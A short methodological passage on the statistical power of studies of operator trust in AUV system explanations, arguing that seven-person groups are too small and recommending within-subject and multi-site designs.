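The 2018 study of explanation length compared three forms of explanation, with seven AUV professionals in each group. A comparison between two groups this small would miss a medium difference in trust about six times out of seven, so a finding of "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that two forms work equally well.

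Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do detect. With seven people per group, a difference has to reach about 1.2 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, any study of this size that finds a significant effect will report one more than twice as large.

A study needs fewer people if each operator tries both versions, because differences between individuals then matter less. Detecting a medium effect takes about 34 people if the effect size, *d*, is the average change within a person divided by the standard deviation of those changes. Tatasciore and colleagues used this design and calculated that 73 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43. But operators may carry over what they learn from one version to the other, so half should start with each.

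Giving every operator more decisions also makes each person's score more precise, especially if the missions include enough faults to measure correct rejections. However, it does not make a few operators from one company representative of operators elsewhere. Several AUV organisations could run the same simulated missions with their own staff and combine the results, as the Western Australian team did with its six experiments.
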